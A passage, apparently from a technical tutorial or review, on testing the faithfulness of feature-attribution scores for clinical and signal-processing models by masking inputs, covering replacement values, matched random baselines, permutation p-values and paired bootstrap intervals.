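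The effect may also differ between patients. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that a classifier may have learned to associate a replacement such as zero with one class, which makes the test work differently for different predictions. In intensive care, the average patient survives, so filling in averages can change a high predicted risk a lot and a low one very little. Testers can detect this by reporting results for cases and non-cases separately.

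Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, compared 23 ways of altering time series, using five kinds of network and twelve kinds of relevance score. An unsuitable replacement could drive a predicted probability from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, however relevant the altered readings were. The masking curve then falls steeply for any ranking, so a tester who masks only the top-ranked inputs will think the scores are excellent. No replacement was best for every data set and network, and the best choice depended partly on what the model had learned to use.

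Comparing with random masking partly controls for the effect of the replacement itself, because the randomly chosen inputs are replaced in the same way. But gradient × input multiplies by the input's value, so inputs far from zero tend to rank high, and replacing them with zero changes them most. Masking the top-ranked inputs may therefore degrade the model's output more than masking random ones partly because it changes the input values more.

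Retraining the model on masked records would bring them into the training distribution, but it would also produce a different model. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its outputs $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on intact ones, and recommend a separate correction for each share of inputs masked. This can correct a skewed average risk, but it can't improve the AUC of a model with a single log-odds output, because applying the same line with a positive slope to every patient's output keeps the patients in the same order.

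### Eight replacements

| Replacement | What it assumes | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "absent" or "average" | Standardised values, counts |
| Mean or median | A typical value is not evidence | Numeric inputs with one common range |
| "Missing" token or never-measured state | The model learned to handle missing entries | Inputs often missing in training |
| Patient's average over time | Only departures from the patient's usual level matter | Repeated vital signs, scored hour by hour |
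| Interpolation | A straight line between neighbours removes the relevant detail | Densely sampled signals |
| Values shuffled between patients | Inputs can vary independently | Global rankings tested with the AUC |
| Draws conditional on the other inputs | A second model can generate realistic values | Correlated laboratory panels |
| Blocked attention | The network can cope without the token | Transformers with one token per code or image patch |

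Neither zero nor the mean is automatically a neutral replacement, and for standardised inputs they are the same value. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, a mean of 0.47 doesn't correspond to any patient. A few very ill patients can pull the mean of an inflammation marker well above the typical result, so the median is a better choice there. Zero may also be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, in which low values show that the muscle isn't contracting. Replacing those values with zero would change little, even if the model relied on them completely.

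A "missing" token works only if the model learned to use it in training. Otherwise, the numbers that represent it are arbitrary. The never-measured state that Ou and Li used in SepsisLens is more natural for a test that doctors order occasionally than for heart rate, which is recorded for nearly every intensive-care patient.

The patient's own average answers a narrower question. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, studied a network that predicts death from 48 hourly readings of 31 variables. They replaced the most important readings with that patient's average for the same variable:

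$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} x_{t',i}$$

This replacement rarely reversed a prediction, which is unsurprising because a patient whose lactate stays at 6 for two days still has a lactate of 6 after masking. It removes peaks and trends but keeps the level, so it is useful for testing whether a particular hour mattered but is a poor test of whether lactate mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a moving average over nearby hours and a version that uses only past readings, both of which keep even more of the local level.

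Shuffling replaces each patient's value with another patient's. Every value is real, and the input keeps its usual spread but loses its connection with the outcome, as required for a test based on the AUC. Shuffling can still create impossible records, such as a man's record with a pregnancy code. It helps to take a variable's whole history from one other patient, along with any flags that mark it as measured, and to repeat the shuffle several times.

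Conditional draws avoid impossible combinations by generating the masked inputs $x_S$ from the remaining ones $x_{\bar S}$ and averaging the predictions:

$$f_{\text{masked}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(x_S \mid x_{\bar S})}\big[f(b, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional draws also restore any information about the masked input that the other inputs contain. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes a network that fills in missing blood results. When the researchers hid known haemoglobin values, the network's average error was only 0.072 standard deviations, because haemoglobin can be predicted from related blood counts. Suppose a risk model used haemoglobin and nothing else from the blood count. Replacing haemoglobin with a conditional draw would barely change the prediction, although the model relied on it heavily. Conditional draws measure the information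 that only the masked input supplies, which can be far less than the model takes from it.

Blocking attention removes a token inside a transformer instead of changing its value. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw attention score that entry $j$ gives entry $i$, and $m_i$ is 0 for masked entries and 1 for the rest, the attention weights become

$$p_{ij} = \frac{m_i\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} m_{i'}\, e^{s_{i'j}}}$$

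When attention to a masked entry is blocked, the attention weights on the other entries increase to compensate. The block has to apply in every layer, or information from the masked entry can reach neighbouring entries in an early layer. Blocking a diagnosis code produces an input close to a record without that code, which is common in the training data. The method is less useful for the laboratory model above because one token holds all 39 results for a day, so blocking it would remove the whole day's results instead of a single test.

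### Masking the value or the fact of measurement

Missing values in health records carry information, because a model can learn from how much testing doctors order. In the laboratory study, a model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached a mean AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model.

Many models receive a "was measured" indicator with each value, so the tester has to decide what to do with both when masking. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of death for each standard deviation that lactate is above the mean, and another 0.8 if lactate was measured. A patient's lactate is two standard deviations above the mean.

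| What the tester changes | Meaning of the masked record | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the mean, indicator stays at 1 | Someone measured lactate and it was average | 1.0 |
| Value to the mean, indicator to 0 | Nobody measured lactate | 1.8 |
| Value stays, indicator to 0 | Contradictory | 0.8 |

The mask in the first row checks how much the model relies on the result, and the mask in the second checks how much it relies on the result and the decision to order the test together. Either is reasonable, as long as the ranking treats the value and its indicator the same way the mask does.

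*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used the second option on every day of the record. Only 43.1% of the daily values were real measurements, and the filling-in network supplied the rest before they reached the prediction model. After that step every indicator equals 1, so the indicators carry no information about which tests doctors ordered. Setting an indicator to 0 therefore gives the model an input that does not occur in normal use.

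If the training records looked the same, the response to that zero is partly arbitrary. For one test with value $x$, the first layer computes

$$h = wx + v \cdot 1 + c$$

where $v$ is the indicator's weight and $c$ the intercept. Only the sum $v + c$ affects the predictions, so the training data cannot determine $v$ by itself. Masking the indicator shifts $h$ by $-v$, an amount that may depend on little more than the random weights the network started with.

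This probably doesn't explain the main results. The largest drops in AUC included 0.043 for an estimate of kidney filtration when predicting kidney disease and 0.036 for glucose when predicting diabetes. Arbitrary shifts would be unlikely to produce large drops for tests so relevant to each disease. The shifts could still distort the sizes of the drops and the order of the weaker inputs. Running the test again with the indicators left at 1 would separate the two effects.

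In the same study, the researchers also kept the prediction model fixed but filled gaps with each patient's last value, which lowered the mean AUC over groups of diseases from 0.701 to 0.680. Filling gaps with medians lowered it to 0.676. A model trained without the filling-in network did about as well as the original, with a median AUC that differed by only 0.001. The simpler fill-ins therefore seem to have hurt mainly because the fixed model hadn't been trained on them. A loss of 0.02 is about half the size of the kidney result, so it is large enough to distort a masking test.

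### How zero masking favoured gradient × input

The clearest evidence that the replacement can determine which relevance scores look best comes from *xECGArch* (Goettling, Hammer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from ten-second electrocardiograms. The short-term network processes 0.6 seconds at a time, roughly one beat, and the long-term network processes the whole recording. The researchers ranked the readings in each recording by 13 kinds of relevance score and masked them in order, once by replacing them with zeros and once by drawing a straight line between the remaining readings.

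They recorded the model's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse. They then measured the area under the curve of loss against the amount of masking, as a share of the rectangle formed by the maximum loss and the full range of masking. The paper calls this share the "relative AUC", and a higher value means that the loss rose earlier in the masking.

| Ranking | Zero, short-term | Zero, long-term | Interpolation, short-term | Interpolation, long-term |
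|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.529 | 0.712 | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| LRP-Z | 0.490 | 0.603 | 0.217 | 0.230 |
| LRP-ε | 0.459 | 0.660 | 0.220 | 0.168 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.261 | 0.350 | 0.248 | 0.852 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.546 | 0.817 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.232 | 0.297 | 0.427 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.129 | 0.087 |

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation. Deep Taylor decomposition is a related method that counts only evidence for a prediction. Grad-CAM+ stretches a coarse map from a late layer of the network to cover the trace.

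With zeros, gradient × input was the best of all 13 methods on both networks. With interpolation it fell behind at least two methods on the short-term network and three on the long-term one. Deep Taylor decomposition went the other way. A tester who used only zeros would have found it no better than random masking, whereas Goettling and colleagues chose it as the most trustworthy method on the strength of the interpolation results. (Their text gives 0.125 for its short-term score with zeros, where the table has 0.209. Both are below random.)

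Zero masking favours gradient × input because the score estimates the effect of zeroing an input. If a reading of 0.60 lies between neighbours of 0.59 and 0.61, zeroing changes it by 0.60, while interpolation leaves it unchanged. Gradient × input gives the reading the same score in both tests, but that score estimates only the effect of zeroing. LRP-Z and LRP-ε are nearly the same as gradient × input in ReLU networks such as these, and their results rose and fell with those of gradient × input.

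Zero was also an odd value for a heart trace. Goettling and colleagues had scaled the signals to lie between 0 and 1, so zero was the bottom of the scale, not the resting line between beats. Zeroing a reading on the resting line therefore creates a sudden downward spike. Gradient × input often gave its highest scores to the quiet stretches just before a wave, which would make sense if the network responded to a spike there as it would to a wave. In that case, the scores could accurately reflect the effect of zeroing but still mislead a cardiologist about what the network uses in an ordinary trace.

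Goettling and colleagues prefer interpolation because interpolating over randomly chosen readings had almost no effect until about 70% of them were masked, whereas replacing random readings with zeros did damage from the start. This shows that interpolation adds little noise. But at 500 readings a second, a masked reading's neighbours are only two milliseconds away, so drawing a straight line between them restores it almost perfectly. Interpolation removes a wave only when the ranking masks the whole wave. It therefore probably favours smooth maps, such as those from Grad-CAM+, over scattered ones, regardless of which are more faithful.

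Another problem with interpolation is that it can erase features but not add them. The P wave, a small bump before each normal heartbeat, disappears in atrial fibrillation. Drawing straight lines can't restore it, so masking is unlikely to turn a trace with fibrillation into a normal one. Goettling and colleagues suggest that an ideal test would swap such features between classes.

Gradient × input beat random masking in all four comparisons. Its lead was 0.277 and 0.409 when zeros replaced the masked inputs, and 0.141 and 0.153 when interpolated values did. The experiment supports the claim that the scores carry some information about these networks. It undermines any claim, based on the zero results alone, that they are the best scores available.

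### Evidence from medical images

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared replacements on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They masked patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, or blocked attention to them, and measured the area under the masking curve for the model's confidence. A lower area means that masking patches in the ranked order reduced confidence more.

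With black patches, random masking scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM, one of the two strongest methods, scored 0.347, a gap of only 0.008. The gap was 0.077 with white patches, 0.153 with the lowest intensity and 0.176 with blocked attention. The black patches were set to ten standard deviations below the mean, a value outside the range of the test scans. A model that gave every black-patched scan the same three probabilities would average about 0.333, so the random result is consistent with a network that had largely stopped responding to the patient. Comparing with random masking can't help much once both curves have fallen to about this level.

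Poolpol and colleagues recommend blocked attention because they consider it the most principled choice and because it separated the methods more clearly. Clear separation is the weaker reason, since zero masking also separated methods clearly in the heart study, but did so by favouring those that estimate the effect of zeroing. In Poolpol and colleagues' study, masking with the lowest intensity did nearly as well as blocked attention, which suggests that much of the trouble with black patches came from their extreme value.

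Geiger and colleagues rejected masking tests for their purpose. In oesophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI, they replaced pixels with the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average of healthy training images at the same position. The results changed with the replacement, and they found no clear criterion for choosing one.

They also built a reference map by taking integrated gradients scores and deleting everything outside the diseased region that experts had outlined. They expected masking by this map to lower the model's confidence quickly, but it did not do so reliably on any of the three data sets. Either the model was using evidence outside the outlined region, or the strange inputs were causing the drop in confidence, and their experiment could not determine which.

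The study aimed to find scores that point to the disease, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A faithful map may well extend beyond the outline, so the reference map's failure need not count against masking as a test of faithfulness. However, the dependence of the results on the replacement does count against it, and is a good reason not to trust a result from only one replacement.

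### Choosing and reporting two replacements

It is sensible to mask first with a value that the input often took in the training data, then with a second value that would fail in a different way. When the scores are gradient × input, at least one of the two values should be nonzero.

| Input | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value often missing in training | Never-measured state, including the indicator | Another patient's value and indicator |
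| Vital sign almost always present | Another patient's whole history | Median, with the indicator left at "measured" |
| Diagnosis or drug code in a transformer | Blocked attention | A code from another patient |
| Heart trace or similar signal | Interpolation across whole waves | The matching stretch of another patient's trace |
| Image patch in a transformer | Blocked attention | The image's lowest intensity |

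The tester should choose both replacements before seeing any results, and compute the ranking once so that only the replacement differs. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) follows this pattern in its deletion test, which ranks the segments of each time series once and specifies three replacements: zeros, equal weight on every concept the model uses, and the average from the training data at that position.

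A report should state the exact replacement values in original units, how indicators were treated, and whether the mask covers one reading or the whole history. It should also give the average predicted risk before and after random masking, which shows how far the replacement alone shifts predictions. For each replacement, it should show the results for top-ranked and random inputs side by side. If the ranking beats random masking with only one of the two replacements, the report should limit its claim to that replacement and avoid averaging the two results, because the average would hide the disagreement.

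## Building a fair random baseline

Random masking measures how much damage to expect from masking a given number of inputs chosen without regard to their rank. Only the extra damage from masking the top-ranked inputs is evidence for the ranking.

Comparing with random masking works only if the random masks resemble the ranked ones in everything except the ranking. Masking the same number of inputs is nearly fair for 31 vital signs and laboratory values, but it can be badly unfair for diagnosis and drug codes.

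### How sparse codes inflate the result

Suppose a model accepts 1,000 codes and each patient has 20 of them on record. A randomly chosen code has a 2% chance of appearing in a given record, so the number of recorded entries that 10 random codes remove per patient is, on average,

$$10 \times \frac{20}{1000} = 0.2$$

About 82% of patients lose no entries, so their predictions cannot change. If the 10 top-ranked codes are each found in 30% of patients, masking them removes $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ entries per patient on average, 15 times as many as random masking.

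This can be misleading. For example, a model might add 0.1 to the log-odds for every recorded code, so that no code matters more than any other when it occurs. If masking the top 10 codes lowers the log-odds by 0.3 on average and masking a random 10 lowers them by 0.02, the ranking seems to beat chance by a factor of 15. Common codes do affect this model's predictions more overall, but a tester could have found them by counting, without computing gradients.

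The same mistake is even worse for a local ranking. Masking a patient's top 10 codes removes 10 recorded entries, while masking 10 codes drawn from all 1,000 again removes 0.2 on average. The random draws should come only from the 20 codes in that patient's record. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) follow this rule with text and images. Their random masks contain as many features as the ranked ones and skip padding, the filler added to bring short inputs to a standard length.

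Short records cause a milder problem in the other direction. If a patient has 20 codes, a random 10 will include five of the top 10 on average, which shrinks the gap between the two masks' effects. If a patient has only 10 codes, the masks are identical and the gap is zero for any ranking. It is better to keep $k$ well below the number of recorded entries and to leave out patients with too few.

### What to match

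| Ranking or data | What to match | How to draw the random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Local ranking of codes | Number of recorded entries | Choose only from codes in that patient's record |
| Global ranking of codes | Prevalence | Replace each top-ranked code with a random one about as common |
| Time series | Length and contiguity | Move the ranked mask to a random position in time |
| Mixed clinical data | Feature group | Replace a laboratory test with a laboratory test, a drug with a drug |

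*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows how to match on frequency, using features extracted from inside neural networks. It pairs each feature of interest with the unused control nearest in frequency rank, and drops the feature if no control lies within a set distance, called a caliper. Before matching, the average frequencies of the two groups differed by 0.715 standard deviations. A caliper of five percentile points cut this difference to 0.034 but kept only 55.2% of the features. A caliper of 20 points kept 86.2% and left a difference of 0.165.

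Matching diagnosis codes by percentile rank of prevalence is risky because a few codes are very common and most are rare. Among 1,000 codes, five percentile points span 50 codes, so hypertension, which 60% of patients have, might be paired with a code that 8% have. Matching on prevalence itself, say to within a fifth of its value, prevents this. If no other code is nearly as common as hypertension, it has no fair control, and the tester should leave it out of the comparison and say so.

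Another option is to match the total amount removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a test of language models' reasoning, adds random features to the control until it removes about as much as the ranked set does. In the example above, a random mask would need about 150 codes to remove three entries per patient. It would then lower the log-odds by 0.3, the same as the ranked mask, and correctly show that the ranking had found only common codes.

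The size of the change matters as well as the number of entries masked, because gradient × input tends to give the highest ranks to the inputs that masking changes most. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) shows that matching on frequency may not be enough. It compares rare features from a trained dictionary of network features with equally frequent ones from an untrained dictionary. The trained features had a smaller effect than the untrained ones (ratio 0.683), but a larger effect relative to the size of each intervention (ratio 1.687). Both 95% intervals excluded one.

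A tester can add a control whose inputs lie about as far from their replacement values as the top-ranked inputs do. If masking the top-ranked inputs does more damage than masking these controls, the gradients contribute something beyond the distances. Splitting the results by size serves a similar purpose. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with five random controls of similar size, and finds more damage than in the controls even among the smallest quarter of features. But matching on size is stricter than faithfulness requires. An extremely high lactate may dominate a prediction because it is extreme, and a faithful score should reflect that. It is therefore best to report the size-matched result alongside the ordinary one.

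Matching the random masks to the top-ranked inputs by feature group also changes what the comparison tests. If the top-ranked inputs are laboratory tests and the random masks mostly cover drugs, the comparison shows mainly that the model relies more on laboratory tests than on drugs. If the random masks cover the same number of laboratory tests instead, the comparison shows whether the ranking can also tell more important laboratory tests from less important ones. Matching also removes a difference in how the inputs are masked, because laboratory values and drug codes usually need different replacements.

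### A matched test in atrial fibrillation

Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, tested a network that detects atrial fibrillation from ten-second electrocardiograms. It had an AUC of 0.975 on a sample of 20,000 recordings, 1,308 of them with fibrillation. The researchers hid one part of every heartbeat at a time, across all 12 leads. As a control, they hid the same total duration at random positions.

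| Hidden part | Fall in AUC | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| P-wave interval | 0.268 | 0.674 |
| QRS complex | 0.250 | 0.808 |
| T wave | 0.019 | 0.265 |
| Random intervals | 0.014 | 0.110 |

In fibrillation, irregular electrical activity fills the interval where the P wave would be. Hiding that interval lowered the AUC about 20 times as much as hiding random intervals of the same length, which lowered it by only 0.014. That small drop rules out the objection that the network fails whenever a stretch of that length is hidden. The sample is also much too large for chance differences between patients to explain the gap.

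Masking the P-wave interval also hides the same part of every beat, while random masking leaves that part intact in many beats, which the network could still use. The T-wave result largely resolves this concern, because the T wave also recurs in every beat and hiding it lowered sensitivity by only 0.019. That drop was still more than twice the one from random masking, so the network does make some use of the T wave.

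The paper gives one random result for three regions, and the random mask can match the duration of all three exactly only if they are equally long. The gaps for the P wave and the QRS complex are large enough that a modest mismatch would hardly matter, but it could account for the T wave's difference of 0.005.

This experiment tested regions that the researchers chose in advance, so it supports a claim about the network, not about any relevance score. In a second experiment, they deleted time points in order of their integrated gradients scores. Deleting the top 10% lowered the AUC by 0.072, while deleting a random 10% lowered it by 0.010. When they deleted 50%, the AUC fell by 0.314 for the top-ranked points and 0.032 for random ones.

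This control matches the number of masked time points but not their arrangement. High scores tend to come in runs because neighbouring readings belong to the same wave, while random time points are scattered. Scattered deletions usually leave neighbouring readings in place, and these contain almost the same information as the deleted ones, so random masking may do less damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would slide the ranked mask along the recording by a random amount, wrapping around at the end. This would keep the number, lengths and spacing of the gaps and change only their position.

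### The number of random draws

A single random mask may happen to contain the model's most important input, or nothing the model uses. Testers therefore repeat the draw $B$ times and look at the whole distribution of damage. If $b$ of the draws do at least as much damage as the ranked mask, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 199 draws, three of them at least as damaging as the ranked mask, $p = 4/200 = 0.02$.

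Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why one must be added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the ranking were no better than a random choice, the ranked mask would be one more random draw. It would be equally likely to take any place when all $B + 1$ masks are sorted by damage, so its chance of being among the top $b + 1$ would be $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal conditions and proofs, and notes that adding the original permutation to the random draws leads to the same formula.

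With five random draws, the best possible result is that masking the top-ranked features does the most damage of the six maskings, so the p-value can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17. Five draws are enough to roughly estimate the average damage from random masking, but statistical significance at the usual 5% level takes at least 19 draws, and the 1% level takes at least 99.

People often use $b/B$ instead, which gives a p-value of zero when no random draw matches the ranked mask. Phipson and Smyth show that this makes false positives more common. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, a worthless ranking would pass with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The error becomes serious when there are many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

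Masking tests usually involve fewer comparisons, but there can still be enough to require a correction. For example, five values of $k$ and two replacements make ten tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten gives 0.005, which requires at least 199 draws. Choosing one value of $k$ before seeing the results reduces the number of tests, and therefore the number of draws needed.

When there are few possible masks, the tester should run them all. A model with 31 variables, for example, has only 31 masks of size one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.032.

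The average damage from random masks can hide a wide spread. *ToxLens* (2026), which presents a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic, tested 50 random masks on each of ten molecules per type of toxicity. Masking the highest-scoring fifth of a molecule's atoms lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, while masking the same number of random atoms lowered them by only 0.04. But for one type of toxicity the median p-value was 0.16, so for a typical molecule about seven of the 50 random masks lowered the log-odds at least as much as the ranked mask did. Random masks can also raise the log-odds, which may be why their average effect was so close to zero. The paper treats these p-values as coarse diagnostics rather than confirmatory tests.

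For a global ranking, each random draw is one set of inputs masked in every patient, and results can vary a lot between sets. For a local ranking, each draw gives every patient a separate random mask, so most of the random variation averages out across patients. If the change in one patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 0.10 between draws, the average change over 1,000 patients has a standard deviation of about 0.003. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which masked parts of image networks, repeated its random control only three times over 3,000 images and still had standard deviations below 0.0015.

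In that situation even a tiny advantage will produce the smallest possible p-value, so the size of the gap is more informative. Reporting how often the ranked mask beats a patient's own random masks also helps. Ou and Li use random controls in a clinical study, as do Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026) in *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*.

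### Uncertainty about the patients

The p-value treats the patients as fixed, so it can't show whether the result would hold in a different group. A paired bootstrap over patients addresses this.

1. Store every patient's prediction under the ranked mask and under each random mask.
2. Draw patients with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
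3. Compute the AUC under the ranked mask and the average AUC under the random masks in this sample, and subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The model doesn't have to run again, because the bootstrap only reuses stored predictions.

The bootstrap is paired because each sample uses the same patients for both masks. A sample with many difficult cases lowers both AUCs, and subtraction removes most of that shared effect. With $A_{\text{rand}}$ and $A_{\text{top}}$ for the two AUCs,

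$$\text{Var}(A_{\text{rand}} - A_{\text{top}}) = \text{Var}(A_{\text{rand}}) + \text{Var}(A_{\text{top}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{top}})$$

If each AUC has a standard error of 0.010 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045. Treating the AUCs as independent would give 0.014 and could make a real difference look like noise. For the same reason, checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare the masks.

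If patients contribute several records, the tester has to resample patients and keep each patient's records together. One of the data sets that Mishra and colleagues used has 1,435 recordings from only 105 people. They estimate that resampling recordings instead of people would make the confidence interval for the network's AUC about half as wide as it should be.

When the tester records predicted risk instead of the AUC, each patient has their own gap between the ranked and random curves, so a simpler test works. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) computes this gap for each of 30 sales series, then uses a t-test to check whether the average gap differs from zero. The AUC needs the bootstrap because it can only be calculated for a group of patients.

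A narrow bootstrap interval can't replace the p-value. Suppose masking by a global ranking lowers the AUC by 0.020 and random masking lowers it by 0.018 on average. With enough patients, the interval for the difference might run from 0.001 to 0.003, which excludes zero. But if 40 of 99 random masks lowered the AUC at least as much as the ranked mask did, $p$ is 0.41.

### The expected curve for a random order

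It is tempting to skip the random draws and compare a masking curve with a straight line from the unmasked output to the fully masked one. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out when this is justified. They replace a record's $n$ inputs with reference values one at a time and measure the area between the resulting curve and the straight line. Averaged over all random orders, the area is

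$$\mathbb{E}[\text{area}] = \frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} \frac{1 - |S|}{1 + |S|}\,\Delta_S$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of inputs, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in a set, and $\Delta_S$ is the part of the set's joint effect that its smaller subsets don't explain. For two inputs,

$$\Delta_{\{1,2\}} = f(\text{both masked}) - f(\text{1 masked}) - f(\text{2 masked}) + f(\text{neither masked})$$

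Single inputs contribute nothing to the sum because $1 - |S|$ is zero, so the expected random curve is exactly the straight line in a model without interactions. An interaction between two inputs bends the curve because it takes effect only after the tester has masked both, which happens on average about two-thirds of the way through a random order.

When creatinine and urea are both high, the kidney alarm's output is 1 before masking, 1 after masking either value, and 0 after masking both. The straight line passes through 0.5 after one value is masked, so the random curve lies above it. For a product of two inputs, the output drops from 1 to 0 after the first masking and stays there, so the random curve lies below the line. Using the straight line as the baseline can therefore make a good ranking look bad when the evidence is redundant, or a useless ranking look good when the output is a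 product.

Hama and colleagues observed this in a network that estimates a mass from measurements of electron collisions. For each of 2,000 collisions, they replaced the inputs with those of another collision chosen at random. One replacement order was meant to raise the output as fast as possible and was scored by the area above the line, and another was meant to lower it as fast as possible and was scored by the area below the line.

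| Ranking | Raising the output | Lowering the output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 28.430 | 10.643 |
| Gradient × input | 14.677 | 1.839 |
| Gradient alone | 1.707 | −5.571 |
| Random | 3.795 | −3.797 |

At raising the output, the gradient alone scored 1.707, which beat the straight line but not the 3.795 of a random order. At lowering the output, gradient × input beat random by 5.6, although its score of 1.839 seems poor. The two random scores almost cancel, as expected in theory. Random orders follow the same average curve in both tests, so the area above the line in one is the negative of the area below it in the other. A tester can therefore compare the sum of a method's two scores with zero, even when the model has interactions.

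With average values as the reference instead, gradient × input scored 21.610 at raising the output, slightly ahead of integrated gradients at 21.549. The inputs were standardised, so their average was zero, which is also the reference value built into gradient × input.

The result applies to the model's output for one record, not to the AUC over many patients. It also depends on the scale of the output. Logistic regression has no interactions in the log-odds but has interactions of every order on the probability scale, so its random curve may not be straight when the output is a probability. Measuring the random curve is safer than assuming its shape. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, measures the area over the curve for a random order and subtracts it from the area for the ranked order.

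### Comparisons harder to beat than chance

A ranking can beat random masking even if it contains very little information about the model. Several non-random rankings are stricter baselines and take little compute.

Masking the bottom-ranked inputs checks whether low scores are right. A ranking that identifies the three most important inputs but orders the rest badly would still beat random masking at $k = 3$. If its low scores are also accurate, masking the bottom inputs should do less damage than masking random ones. This check can expose saturation, as in the kidney alarm, where creatinine and urea both score zero but masking them together silences the alarm. For signed scores, the bottom group should be the inputs with scores closest to zero, because inputs with the most negative scores strongly lower the risk.

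*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) masks the inputs of cancer models in three orders: most important first, least important first, and random. In most of the cohorts, masking the important inputs first changed the output much earlier. The paper concludes that all the plots show at least moderate faithfulness, but this is hard to accept for breast cancer, where the two ranked curves were very close together. *CVTA* (2026) compares only the three variables with the most attention and the three with the least, and finds almost no effect from the bottom three. This supports their low scores, but without a random control it is unclear how much effect three arbitrary variables would have had.

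Ordering codes by prevalence is a demanding comparison for a global ranking. Masking the 10 most common codes removes more recorded entries than masking any other 10, so a ranking that lowers the model's performance more must have found codes to which the model responds more strongly. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* similarly compares its explanation of a model of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer with the unweighted frequency of the rules. A ranking designed to find rare codes with large effects can still be useful, even though it will often do worse than the prevalence order when the measure is the AUC over all patients.

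Masking features in order of variance tests whether the scores reflect anything beyond how much the inputs vary. Inputs that vary widely tend to get large gradient × input scores on average, even if the model's slopes are all alike. The tester should compute the variance on the scale that the model receives, since otherwise the order depends on the units. If the inputs are standardised, every variance is 1 and the comparison is meaningless. For codes found in fewer than half of patients, ordering by variance is the same as ordering by prevalence. The comparison is most useful for signals such as heart traces, where the equivalent for a single trace is to rank readings by their height. Gradient × input scores tended to follow signal height in the study by Gumpfer and colleagues, so beating that order would show that the gradients add something.

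A feature's position alone can also be a strong guide to its relevance. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, includes a control that favours the centre of the picture, whatever the video shows. For health records, the natural equivalent is to rank the most recent entries first. If a relevance score can't beat this ranking, it may reflect only that the model gives more weight to recent events.

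Kim and colleagues use a more selective random control. They rank pairs of features, one from each type of input, by how strongly the two interact, and compare masking the top pairs with masking random pairs from the same pool of high-scoring features. On a task of predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries, masking random pairs lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.679 to 0.570, and masking the top pairs lowered it to 0.560. Masking random pairs from the pool was therefore enough to cause most of the drop, and using the pair ranking added about 0.01. A clinical tester could similarly compare masking the top five inputs with masking a random five of the top 20, to test whether the order among the leading inputs is informative.

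The last comparison ranks inputs by how strongly each one is associated with the outcome on its own, for instance by how far its AUC as a single predictor lies from 0.5. The tester should compute these associations in the training patients so that the ranking does not benefit from the test outcomes. This ranking uses no information about the model, but it can be hard to beat because a well-trained model tends to rely on inputs that predict well.

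Ranking inputs by relevance score and ranking them by association with the outcome should give different results when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose creatinine and urea both predict death, but the model uses creatinine and age and ignores urea. Ranking by association may put creatinine and urea first, so masking the top two removes only one input that the model uses. A faithful relevance ranking would put creatinine and age first, and masking those would do more damage. If masking by relevance does more damage than masking by association, that is good evidence that the scores describe this model and not just the disease. A tie is harder to interpret, because the model may rely most on the inputs that predict best by themselves.

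## Measuring the damage: AUC, predicted risk and a worked example

After choosing a ranking, a replacement and a set of random masks, the tester must decide what to measure before and after masking. Clinical papers often use the AUC because they have already reported it for the intact model. For a local ranking, the AUC can hide a correct result, and if the true outcomes influence the masks, it can produce a very large false result.

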